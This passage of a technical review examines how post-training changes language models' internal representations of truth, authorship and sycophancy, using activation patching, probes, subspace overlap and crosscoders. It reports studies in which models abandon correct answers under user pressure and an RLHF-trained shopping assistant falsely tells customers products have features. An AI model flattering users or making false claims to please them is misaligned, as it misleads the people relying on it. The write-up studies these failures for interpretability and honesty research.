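2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but after that layer replace its activations at some positions, such as the words of the statement, with the saved ones.
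3. Let the base model finish, and calculate the share of the repair that the patch transferred:

share = (d′ patched − d′ base) / (d′ SFT − d′ base)

In OLMo 2, patching the statement after layer 12 raised the base model's d′ from 0.34 to 2.59. The SFT model's d′ was 3.09, so patching closed 82% of the gap between the two models (2.25 of 2.75).

| Patched after layer | Share from the statement | Share from the positions after it |
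|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

SFT changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. The result was similar when the question came after the statement, so the change did not depend on the model knowing the task as it read. The explanation in Laubrock's title, that the base model represented the truth but misread it, is therefore mostly wrong for OLMo 2. It fits Apertus better, where patching the statement transferred at most 23% of the repair, while patching the positions after it transferred 96% by layer 10. But those positions already contain information from the statement through earlier layers, so the patch shows where the difference is at that layer, but not which computation produced it.

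For authorship, the two models' results were reversed. Patching the text transferred part of the loss of sensitivity in Apertus, in layers up to 12, and none in OLMo 2. From layer 14 onwards, the positions after the text carried the difference in both models. Across all six model families, moving probes between the base and final models reduced d′ by an average of at most 0.15 when the probes were applied to the text itself, but by 0.7 to 1.9 when they were applied to the last position in the upper layers. The probes for harmful requests described earlier showed a similar difference between positions.

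Hybrid models can also behave in ways that neither original does. When Laubrock put the first 8 SFT layers of Apertus under the base model's upper layers, the d′ for authorship was −0.50, compared with 0.43 in the base model and −0.04 in the SFT model. On a set of ordinary factual statements, the hybrids stayed close to the originals. Stitching therefore doesn't disrupt every judgement, but it may be unreliable for judgements near chance.

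### Teaching a readout with 2,000 examples

To test whether training data alone can change the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 added judgements about German news articles. The added judgements used correct authorship labels, random authorship labels, or an unrelated question about the article's topic instead. Another version labelled the more formal articles as AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. Laubrock trained each version with three random seeds. The table gives the average d′ of the answers.

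| Test texts | No judgements added | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the fourth, chat messages. Probes refitted to each fine-tuned model did about as well as probes on the base model, including on chat messages. The model's answers on chat messages also correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe fitted to the base model on news text, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. So the fine-tuned model had learned to use differences that the base model already represented, and it kept using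 them on chat messages, where they favored the wrong answer.

Random labels are a useful control when measuring change at the last position. After training on them, moving probes for the newspaper articles between the base and fine-tuned models lowered d′ by 0.86 at that position in the upper layers, compared with only 0.22 with no added judgements. A researcher could easily mistake this reorganisation for a relevant change, even though the answers to those articles hardly differed.

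The experiment shows that a small amount of data can determine the readout, but it doesn't show that OLMo 2's official post-training lowered the model's sensitivity to authorship in this way. Training on only the ordinary conversations, about 2% of the official data, did not reproduce the drop in sensitivity. Laubrock searched the official data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false but none to judge authorship. These counts are consistent with SFT's opposite effects on the two tasks, though many other examples could also have taught the model to handle negation.

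### When decodable information and answers improve together

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tracked probe accuracy and model answers across the training stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using a simpler task. Each prompt pairs several names with tasks, adds distracting text and then asks for one of the tasks. The base model failed on 194 of 400 prompts and the SFT model on 58, and later stages made little difference. Probe accuracy also rose between the base and SFT models, from 0.787 to 0.953. Since both improved, the better answers could come from a clearer representation, a better ability to turn it into an answer, or both.

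Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, an OLMo 3 model's share of correct answers on prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a refitted probe showed no clear trend. The model seems to have become worse at turning what it represents into an answer. But in the study's other test of such training, mentioned earlier, a refitted probe did lose accuracy.

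The study also explains why a probe can be more accurate than the model's answers even if the model lost no information on the way to its output. Suppose a model always gives FALSE a score of 0, and gives TRUE a score of −1 for true statements and −2 for false ones. It answers FALSE every time, while a probe on its activations classifies every statement correctly. But the score for TRUE also perfectly separates true statements from false ones. In signal detection terms, the model has high sensitivity and an extreme criterion.

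To test for a real loss, the researchers compared a classifier fitted to the final activations with one fitted to the scores of the possible answers. The two classifiers showed no clear difference on 193 errors by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at the end of pretraining. However, both were about as accurate as guessing among the six tasks in the prompt, so the test could easily have missed a loss. Laubrock's results avoid the original problem because they use the scores and not just the final answers.

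### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

For sycophancy, the readout has to combine what the model represents with what the user says. Chen and colleagues traced this by patching individual attention heads. They used exam questions that a model answered correctly until the prompt stated a wrong answer. They then copied one head's output at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If Δ is the score of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, the head's effect is

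effect = (Δ patched − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

An effect of 1 means the head alone undoes the opinion's influence. To identify heads that retrieve answers in general, the researchers also used prompts with no opinion and swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, copying the outputs of four early "opinion heads" cut the rate of sycophancy on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. These heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user prefers, not the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied the heads' outputs into an unrelated question, the wrong answer from the first question became only slightly more likely. The effect was about a fifth as large as for the heads that retrieve answers.

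The researchers repeated the patching on the base model and compared each head's effect before and after post-training. Post-training left the retrieval heads almost unchanged. Nine of the ten strongest were the same in both models, and the slope relating their effects in the assistant to those in the base model was 1.01. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also the same in both models, but the slope for the early heads was 1.33. The assistant's ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

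This is some of the most direct evidence that post-training amplifies an existing route for the user's opinion while leaving retrieval intact. But the size of the amplification is uncertain. Choosing the strongest heads in the assistant tends to exaggerate the contrast with the base model, so the slope is a better guide than the averages. The assistant also received its chat template, while the base model received plain text. The formula divides by the opinion's total influence in each model, so a larger effect shows that these heads carry a larger share of that influence, but not that the opinion sways the assistant more. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

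Laubrock's study has related evidence on how much post-trained models respond to what a prompt states. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others said 80%. Going from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal judge's log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Much of this increase arose because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general. Measured in standard deviations of the scores among texts of the same kind, the shift grew less, from 0.9–3.3 in the base models to 2.0–5.3 after post-training.

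### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure whether a model's claims depend on what it believes. They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. For each statement, p is the model's belief that it is true, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The Bullshit Index is

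BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose the beliefs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model affirms the first two statements and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs too. If it affirms the first and last, r is 0 and the index is 1.

The main experiment used a shopping assistant with private information about the products. A customer asked for a feature, and the cheapest product had it, lacked it or had no entry for it. The experiment compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature.

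| What the assistant was told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still tell what was true, but that this had less influence on what it said.

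The rise in false claims is large, but either indifference or bias can raise the index. In the example with four beliefs, suppose the model becomes more willing to affirm things and denies only the last statement. Its claims still follow the order of its beliefs perfectly, but r falls to 0.65 and the index rises from 0.01 to 0.35. The first and last rows of the table suggest that RLHF caused both indifference and bias. With H taken from the first row and F from the last, d′ fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, so the model's claims still depended on what it had been told, but less than before. Meanwhile, c moved from about 0 to −1.2, a strong bias towards saying that the product has the feature.

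The measure of belief is also a model output, not an internal representation of the kind probes measure. Liang and colleagues asked the model about the same feature in a separate multiple-choice question and took p from the probability of the first token of its answer. This probability depends on how the model turns its activations into a multiple-choice answer, which RLHF can also change. If the model does this poorly, p can misrepresent what the activations contain.

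The index therefore compares two outputs, a multiple-choice answer and a sales pitch. This comparison is still useful evidence about honesty, because a model that answers a direct question correctly but tells a customer something false is behaving inconsistently, whatever its activations contain. To test what the model represents as it misleads the customer, researchers could replace p with a truth probe's score on the activations just before the claim. They could then use AUROC to measure how well that score predicts the claim. Unlike the correlation, AUROC does not fall merely because the model says yes more often.

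## Do imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning leave different traces?

Most studies that compare a base model with the assistant built from it cover all of post-training at once, so they cannot show which stage caused a change. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) plausibly changes representations the most, because it can push a model towards answers it would never have written. Two studies found this, but in both, the SFT model also received more training or was less constrained to stay close to the starting model.

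### A subspace for sycophancy

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model to be more or less sycophantic, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. Their data paired 3,480 user messages, such as "All smartphones are spying on us all the time", with one sycophantic and one truthful reply each. They then looked for a subspace, a set of directions in activation space, that captures sycophancy:

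1. A larger Llama model marked the words in each reply that state its position on the user's claim.
2. The researchers measured how much each of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons contributed to its layer's output at those words.
3. They fitted a logistic regression that sets most weights to zero, and kept the neurons whose larger contributions indicated sycophancy. In the base model, there were 92.
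4. They found the axes along which these neurons' contributions varied most, and kept enough axes to cover 90% of the variance. In the base model, this took 29.

The last step ignores the labels, so some of the 29 axes may reflect topic or wording more than sycophancy.

Principal angles show how far such a subspace moves during training. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in the old subspace and any direction in the new one. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until there are k angles for k dimensions. The overlap is the average of their squared cosines:

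S = (1/k) · Σᵢ cos²θᵢ

S is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes that share a line and meet at 60° have principal angles of 0° and 60°, so S = (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

Two other measures describe how the model uses the subspace. Occupancy is the average of ‖z‖² for sycophantic replies minus the average for truthful ones, where z is a reply's position in the subspace. Gain is how quickly the log-odds of the behaviour rise as the researcher steers the model along the subspace. Wang and colleagues call it "rewriting" when the subspace itself moves, and "reweighting" when occupancy, gain or the threshold for the behaviour changes.

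The table shows the final models. Retention is how well the base model's subspace separates sycophantic from truthful replies in the trained model, as a share of how well the trained model's own subspace separates them. The last column is the model's preference for sycophantic replies over truthful ones.

| Training | Aim | Overlap with base | Mean angle | Retention | Preference for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
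| SFT | More sycophancy | 0.77 | 24.7° | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| SFT | Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 22.0° | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| DPO | More sycophancy | 0.94 | 10.1° | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.94 | 9.7° | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| SFT, then DPO | More sycophancy | 0.72 | 29.0° | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| SFT, then DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.70 | 30.9° | 0.82 | 0.30 |

(The paper also gives the last row's overlap as 0.605, but only 0.695 agrees with its other distance figures.) The researchers ran the same experiment on a second behaviour, getting stuck in repetitive text. Averaged over both behaviours, the overlap with the base model was 0.745 after SFT, with a mean angle of 25.1°, and 0.939 after DPO, with a mean angle of 7.6°.

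The effect of SFT looks smaller in the retention column. After SFT towards sycophancy, the subspace had turned by about 25° on average, but the old subspace still separated sycophantic replies from truthful ones 97% as well as the new one. Most of the movement was therefore in directions that hardly matter for that distinction. SFT away from sycophancy had a larger effect, with retention of 81%.

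The effect of DPO may be close to zero. After six steps, the DPO runs that trained towards and away from sycophancy had the same overlap with the base model, 0.9498, and gave the sycophantic replies the same probability, 0.355. Two runs with opposite aims would match this closely only if neither had learned much. The method therefore probably gives an overlap of about 0.95 for a nearly unchanged model, and the final value of 0.94 is hardly lower.

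Selecting neurons separately for each checkpoint could explain why an unchanged model doesn't score 1. In the repetition experiment, the two DPO overlaps were 0.96 (24/25) and 0.92 (23/25), and the other reported distances imply 25-dimensional subspaces. Replacing one or two of the selected neurons would produce exactly these values. The overlap, like the score of a refitted probe, can therefore change even when the model's encoding has not.

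### The objective or the amount of training?

To show that SFT rewrites representations and DPO does not, the two kinds of training would have to be similar in other ways. They were not:

- Behaviour: the two SFT models differ by 0.32 in their preference for sycophancy, but the two DPO models differ by only 0.04. Any training that taught the model so little would probably leave its representations in place.
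- Steps: SFT ran for 120 steps towards sycophancy and 360 away from it, while DPO ran for 60. All runs used 128 examples or pairs per step.
- Learning rate: in the repetition experiment, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO.
- Order: DPO started either from the base model or from an SFT model. No run applied SFT after DPO, so the experiment can't show whether SFT would move the subspace as much at the end of training as at the beginning.
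- Distance from the starting model: the researchers compared the runs at their ends and at equal fractions of their length, but not at points where the models had moved equally far from the base model.

One run suggests that DPO also moves the subspace when it changes behaviour substantially. SFT against repetition left the probability of repetitive text at 0.92 and the overlap at 0.71. DPO then cut the probability to 0.60, and the overlap fell to 0.60. (The text the model actually generated became more repetitive, so DPO changed its behaviour a lot, though not as intended.)

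The evidence for reweighting is even weaker. Wang and colleagues report that DPO on its own usually changed occupancy and gain only modestly, and they conclude that their figures are more direct evidence of a stable subspace than of a change in how the model uses it. All their "reward" runs also used DPO, so the experiment did not test reinforcement learning.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to controlling for distance. They further trained four small assistants, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming, using either SFT or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tested behaviours that this training did not target, such as refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy. The scores changed by 5.0 percentage points on average after SFT and by 1.5 after reinforcement learning.

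Their reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which ordinary SFT lacks. The researchers therefore added one to SFT:

loss = SFT loss + β · KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ. In two of the assistants, raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0 to 0.5 cut the average change in behaviour from 4.7 to 2.3 points. Much of the apparent difference between the two objectives may therefore come from how much each lets the model change. The penalty also reduced improvements, so it can't be used to keep only the good changes.

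### Separation before and after training

Elcock and colleagues also measured activations. For each of seven concepts, they recorded the activations at the last token of contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and calculated

separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two kinds of example. If the averages are 10 units apart before training and 8 afterwards, the ratio is 0.8. SFT lowered the ratio for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning kept it near 1. In a Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a weak KL penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

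The seven concepts did not include honesty, but the same ratio would be easy to calculate for true and false statements. Like any raw distance, the ratio is affected by changes in scale and does not account for how widely the examples spread around their averages.

Across the trained checkpoints, changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. The correlation was 0.81 for refusal, −0.78 for sycophancy (95% confidence interval −0.91 to −0.49) and −0.95 for power-seeking. The tendency to coordinate with other AI systems had the weakest correlation, at 0.57.

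Elcock and colleagues suggest that the negative signs may arise because a direction encodes the absence of a behaviour, or because the behavioural score runs the other way. The first explanation cannot be right, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever one is called positive. If the second is also wrong, a loss of separation goes with worse behaviour for some concepts and better behaviour for others, and a monitor that treated every loss as a warning would often raise false alarms.

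Differences in the amount of training could produce correlations of this size without any direct link between representation and behaviour. The checkpoints come from short and long runs, with and without a penalty, and more training tends to change both the activations and the behaviour. If each change has a correlation of 0.9 with the amount of training and the two are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the value reported for refusal.

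Two observations suggest that the amount of training is not the whole explanation. First, the ratios for stereotypes and coordination stayed fairly stable while others fell, so the training did not compress everything equally. Second, some behaviours, including sycophancy in one example, got worse early in SFT and then partly recovered while the activations kept moving away from those of the starting model. Distance in activation space was therefore a poor guide to behaviour within that run.

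A better test would compare checkpoints with the same KL divergence from their starting model. Another would measure the separation between singular and plural nouns, a distinction that fine-tuning did not target. If that separation predicted sycophancy as well as the sycophancy direction did, the sycophancy direction would add nothing to a general measure of how much the model had changed.

### Effective dimensionality

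A different kind of trace appears when researchers ignore concepts altogether and ask how many dimensions a model uses. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, answer this with a measure called RankMe. They record the last layer's activation at the final token of many texts and find the share of the total variance, pᵢ, along each principal axis. Then

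RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the variance is equal along ten axes and zero along the rest, RankMe is 10. If one axis has 90% of the variance and a second has 10%, it is only 1.4.

During pretraining, RankMe, a measure of effective dimensionality, first falls, then grows two- to threefold while the model memorises common short phrases, and later falls again. For post-training, the researchers used checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. They report that SFT and DPO raised effective dimensionality, while performance improved on data like the training data and worsened on other data. They also report that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered effective dimensionality, while reward rose and answers became less varied.

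RankMe groups DPO with SFT, whereas on the overlap measure in Wang and colleagues' results, only DPO leaves the model almost unchanged. These findings are compatible because a model can use more dimensions overall without moving a particular 29-dimensional subspace. Whether SFT and preference training leave different traces can therefore depend on the measure.

RankMe can't show whether any of these changes concern honesty, because it is calculated from variances alone, without labels. The model in the earlier example has two style axes and a truth axis, with variances of 100, 50 and 1, which gives a RankMe of 1.96. Deleting the truth axis lowers this to 1.89, while cutting the first style axis's variance to 10 instead lowers it to 1.69. Rotating every activation doesn't change RankMe, even if later layers then process truth as style. A rise after SFT could come from new distinctions in tone,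 format or subject.

The same study suggests that the axes with the most variance, which have the most influence on RankMe, matter little for answering questions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered 97.0% of a set of science questions correctly. When Li and colleagues removed the ten axes with the most variance, it still answered 96.6% correctly. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

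### When sycophancy first appears

Behaviour at successive checkpoints can show which stages deserve a closer look. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining. Each test began with a short first-person account of something the narrator had done. The researchers wrote the assistant's verdict themselves, "wrong" or "acceptable", and a user then disagreed. They measured how much more often the model changed the verdict than after a neutral remark:

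capitulation = P(change | user disagrees) − P(change | neutral remark)

The neutral remark matters because models also drop their verdicts without pressure. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model did so 46% of the time at the end of its first stage of pretraining.

In most of the models, capitulation was present before post-training, but it began at different points. In OLMo 3, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions. In K2-Horizon, it was present from the first public checkpoint. In Apertus, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Capitulation typically changed by about 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some models and falling in others.

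The results of Yao and colleagues' study of 13 checkpoints seem to conflict with this. When the user merely said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models they could test in conversation gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group of questions. Released models gave up more than half of their weakly held correct answers.

Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Yao and colleagues challenged answers the model had chosen itself and got right, whereas Huang and Cai challenged verdicts the model may never have favoured. The 0.24 and 0.59 above were also measured with users who stated the opposite opinion, which pushes the model harder than simple doubt. When Yao and colleagues' users named another answer, the Llama 3.1 base model switched to it about half the time. The choice of models also matters, because a recent base model such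 as OLMo 3 has already seen instruction data before post-training.

Neither study supports a general rule about training objectives. In Yao and colleagues' results, the Tülu 3 model gave up its answers most often after SFT, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose after SFT, after DPO and again after the final stage. DPO had opposite effects in the two models, so the data and other training details seem to matter more than the objective.

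### Which questions a model gives way on

Two models can give in to users' disagreement equally often but on different questions. In one of Huang and Cai's accounts, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is severely allergic to them. When a user disagreed with Hermes 3's verdict on this account, the chance that the model would change it rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's own assistant, trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model, the chance rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

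To find out when this pattern forms, the researchers tried to predict a released model's capitulation on each of 240 accounts from an earlier checkpoint. Some verdicts are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added its capitulation on each account and measured how much the error fell:

I = 1 − (error with capitulation added) / (error without it)

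If the squared error falls from 100 to 10, I is 0.9. For six released models that shared a base model with others, the results were:

| Source of the prediction | I |
|---|---|
| The shared base model | At most 0.15 |
| The best sibling, a model trained differently from the same base | At most 0.44 |
| The model's own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 to 0.98 |

The pattern is therefore set mostly during a model's own post-training, even when the overall rate of capitulation was high beforehand. This means testers can better predict where a model will be sensitive to pressure from its own earlier checkpoint than from a sibling model. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the researchers listed the fifth of the accounts on which the released model was most sensitive to pressure. The same list from its own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling and an expected 20% for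 a random list.

A DPO checkpoint is usually close to the end of training, so it would resemble the final model under almost any objective, and the high figures for these checkpoints do not show that preference training has a special role. The change between stages is more informative. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct, I for all kinds of pressure together was 0.53 after SFT and 0.92 after DPO, so a good part of the pattern formed between those two checkpoints. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO barely changes a model, although a change in how the model uses a stable subspace could in principle produce the increase. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, most of the pattern formed even later, during reinforcement learning.

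Huang and Cai made a cleaner comparison using five versions of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no SFT. The base model predicted the pattern of the version trained on mathematics with an I of 0.94, that of the version trained on code with 0.91, and that of the version trained to follow instructions with only 0.33. Reinforcement learning can thus leave a base model's weaknesses almost unchanged or largely replace them, depending on what it rewards.

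Huang and Cai also tested whether activations contain information about the final pattern that behaviour does not yet show, by adding a linear readout of each checkpoint's activations to the prediction. For the DPO checkpoints of the OLMo 3 models, the readout removed at most another 2% of the original error, because their behaviour already matched the final model's. For the SFT checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, it removed another 22%. Activations from unrelated models also reduced the error, by a maximum of 3% to 11% depending on the model being predicted, so only the reduction beyond that is specific to the model's own history.

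A model that gives way in these tests is not necessarily being dishonest, because it may never have agreed with the verdict it gave up. The researchers also ran the tests on 240 factual claims, which would suit a study of honesty better. A study could apply a truth probe to those claims at the SFT and DPO checkpoints, just before the model gives its second verdict. This would show whether the model still represents its first verdict as true when it abandons it and, if so, at which training stage that begins.

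## Can learned feature dictionaries show what post-training added?

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, whereas a probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the texts that most activate a feature and try to infer what it represents. Comparing the features of a base model with those of the assistant trained from it may reveal changes that nobody was looking for.

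The autoencoder first calculates how active each feature j is, then rebuilds the activation x from the active features:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + kⱼ)

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ + c

The vector eⱼ and the number kⱼ determine when feature j is active. The output vector dⱼ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction, and c is the same for every input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token.

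### From one model to two

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, tested whether a dictionary trained on a base model also works on the assistant built from it. When they replaced a middle-layer activation in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant with its reconstruction from the base model's dictionary, the assistant predicted text almost as well as it did with a dictionary trained on its own activations. A small Qwen model gave similar results, but transfer failed in the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training. The researchers had to leave out the longest activation vectors, less than 1% of the total, because the dictionaries reconstructed them badly.

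Transfer suggests that post-training keeps most of a model's features, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. Later in 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models for the same token and calculates one activity value fⱼ per feature. Each feature has two output vectors, bⱼ for rebuilding the base model's activation and aⱼ for the assistant's:

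loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_assistant − x̂_assistant‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖aⱼ‖)

If only the assistant uses a feature, bⱼ should shrink to nothing. The ratio

r = ½ [1 + (‖a‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖)]

is therefore 1 for a feature found only in the assistant, 0 for one found only in the base model and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both. Researchers usually count a feature as assistant-only from 0.9 upwards, which allows a base vector up to a fifth as long as the assistant's. Other definitions exist, so ratios from different papers may not be comparable. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses ‖b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖), for example.

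Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and two specific to one model, each with between 4,000 and 5,000 features. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) also found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many inputs and to mix unrelated meanings.

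### How the penalty makes old features look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the crosscoder's training loss creates many of the apparently new features, and identified two ways this happens.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the assistant's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. A base vector that reproduces the 0.4 adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in penalty. Removing it adds only 0.4² = 0.16 in reconstruction error, so training shrinks it to zero. The ratio becomes 1, although the correct value is 0.8 and the concept is present in both models.

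The second, latent decoupling, occurs because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. A shared feature with activity f adds f(‖b‖ + ‖a‖) to the penalty. Splitting it into a base-only feature and an assistant-only feature, each with activity f, adds f‖b‖ + f‖a‖, the same amount. The crosscoder can then represent one concept twice, and the researcher counts one feature lost and another gained.

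To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take what a supposedly new feature contributes to the assistant's activations, fⱼaⱼ, and find the multiplier β that best fits this contribution to the base model's activations. They do the same for the assistant and divide:

ν = β_base / β_assistant

A ν value near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Intermediate values are ambiguous. A ν of 0.3 could mean that the concept is always present in the base model at 30% of its strength in the assistant, or that it is present at full strength in 30% of cases. Applying the test separately to the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error distinguishes decoupling, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction, from shrinkage, which leaves it in the error.

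Their alternative, a BatchTopK crosscoder, drops the penalty on vector length. For each batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activities and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept into two features uses up two of those n × k activities instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature. The table compares the two methods. A feature counts as falsely new if ν is above 0.6.

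| Models compared | New, usual penalty | Falsely new | New, BatchTopK | Falsely new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion, base and assistant | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base and assistant | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, base and assistant | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 assistant, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
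| Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The corrected figure of 134 for Gemma does not count everything post-training added. In the same BatchTopK dictionary, 301 features have a ν below 0.2, 979 are below 0.4 and 2,035 are below 0.6. The original method's penalty created the separation into three clear groups, which had suggested a natural boundary between old and new features.

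The length of the activations also affects the ratio. If post-training made every activation 50% longer and changed nothing else, r would be 0.67 for every feature, outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Minder and colleagues call shared. They found longer activations in the Gemma assistant, which pushed the ratios up. Rescaling each model's activations to the same average length first would remove this effect.

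### Are the remaining features about honesty?

The features that BatchTopK labels as new in Gemma are much easier to interpret. Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request, and others to jokes, requests for a summary, the requested answer length or questions about the model's own experiences. Two activate when a user states false information, and one of those two has the highest length ratio of all 134 features.

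These two features respond to the truth of what the model reads, the first of the four kinds of honesty described at the start. They would matter for sycophancy if they also helped determine whether the assistant corrects the user. Minder and colleagues' steering examples cover only refusal, such as adding a refusal feature that made the assistant say it could not explain how to make cheese. Weakening a false-information feature on prompts where users state a mistaken belief would show whether the assistant then agrees with them more often.

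It is also uncertain how well the features detect falsehood. The researchers read examples that activated each feature, guessed its meaning and checked the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. A feature that responds to well-known misconceptions could pass this check but miss plausible errors. It is unclear whether the first of the two features is new. Its ν for the base model's reconstruction is 0.33, and only 19 of the 134 features have a higher value. The base model may already have represented that such statements were false, and post-training may have connected this to the role of a user who needs correcting.

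A feature about "knowledge boundaries" may be at least as relevant to honesty. It was strongly active when a user asked for the current gold price, which the model cannot know, and inactive when a user asked what determines that price. A model that uses this feature to admit ignorance would be less likely to make up a price.

About 40% of the new features are active mainly on chat-template tokens, so they may only encode the format of a conversation. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues fed base-model activations into the assistant's later layers at every position except the template tokens, where they kept the assistant's own activations. This brought the predictions about as close to the assistant's normal ones as adding the more assistant-specific half of the top 3,176 features did.

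However, where a feature is active doesn't show what it represents. The template tokens after a user's message come just before the answer, so a model may collect its assessment of the message there. The second false-information feature has 48% of its activity on template tokens, yet it depends on what the user said. The knowledge-boundary feature cannot be tracking format alone, because the two gold-price prompts had the same template. A feature that was equally active after true and false messages would be a poor candidate for an honesty feature, whatever its ratio.

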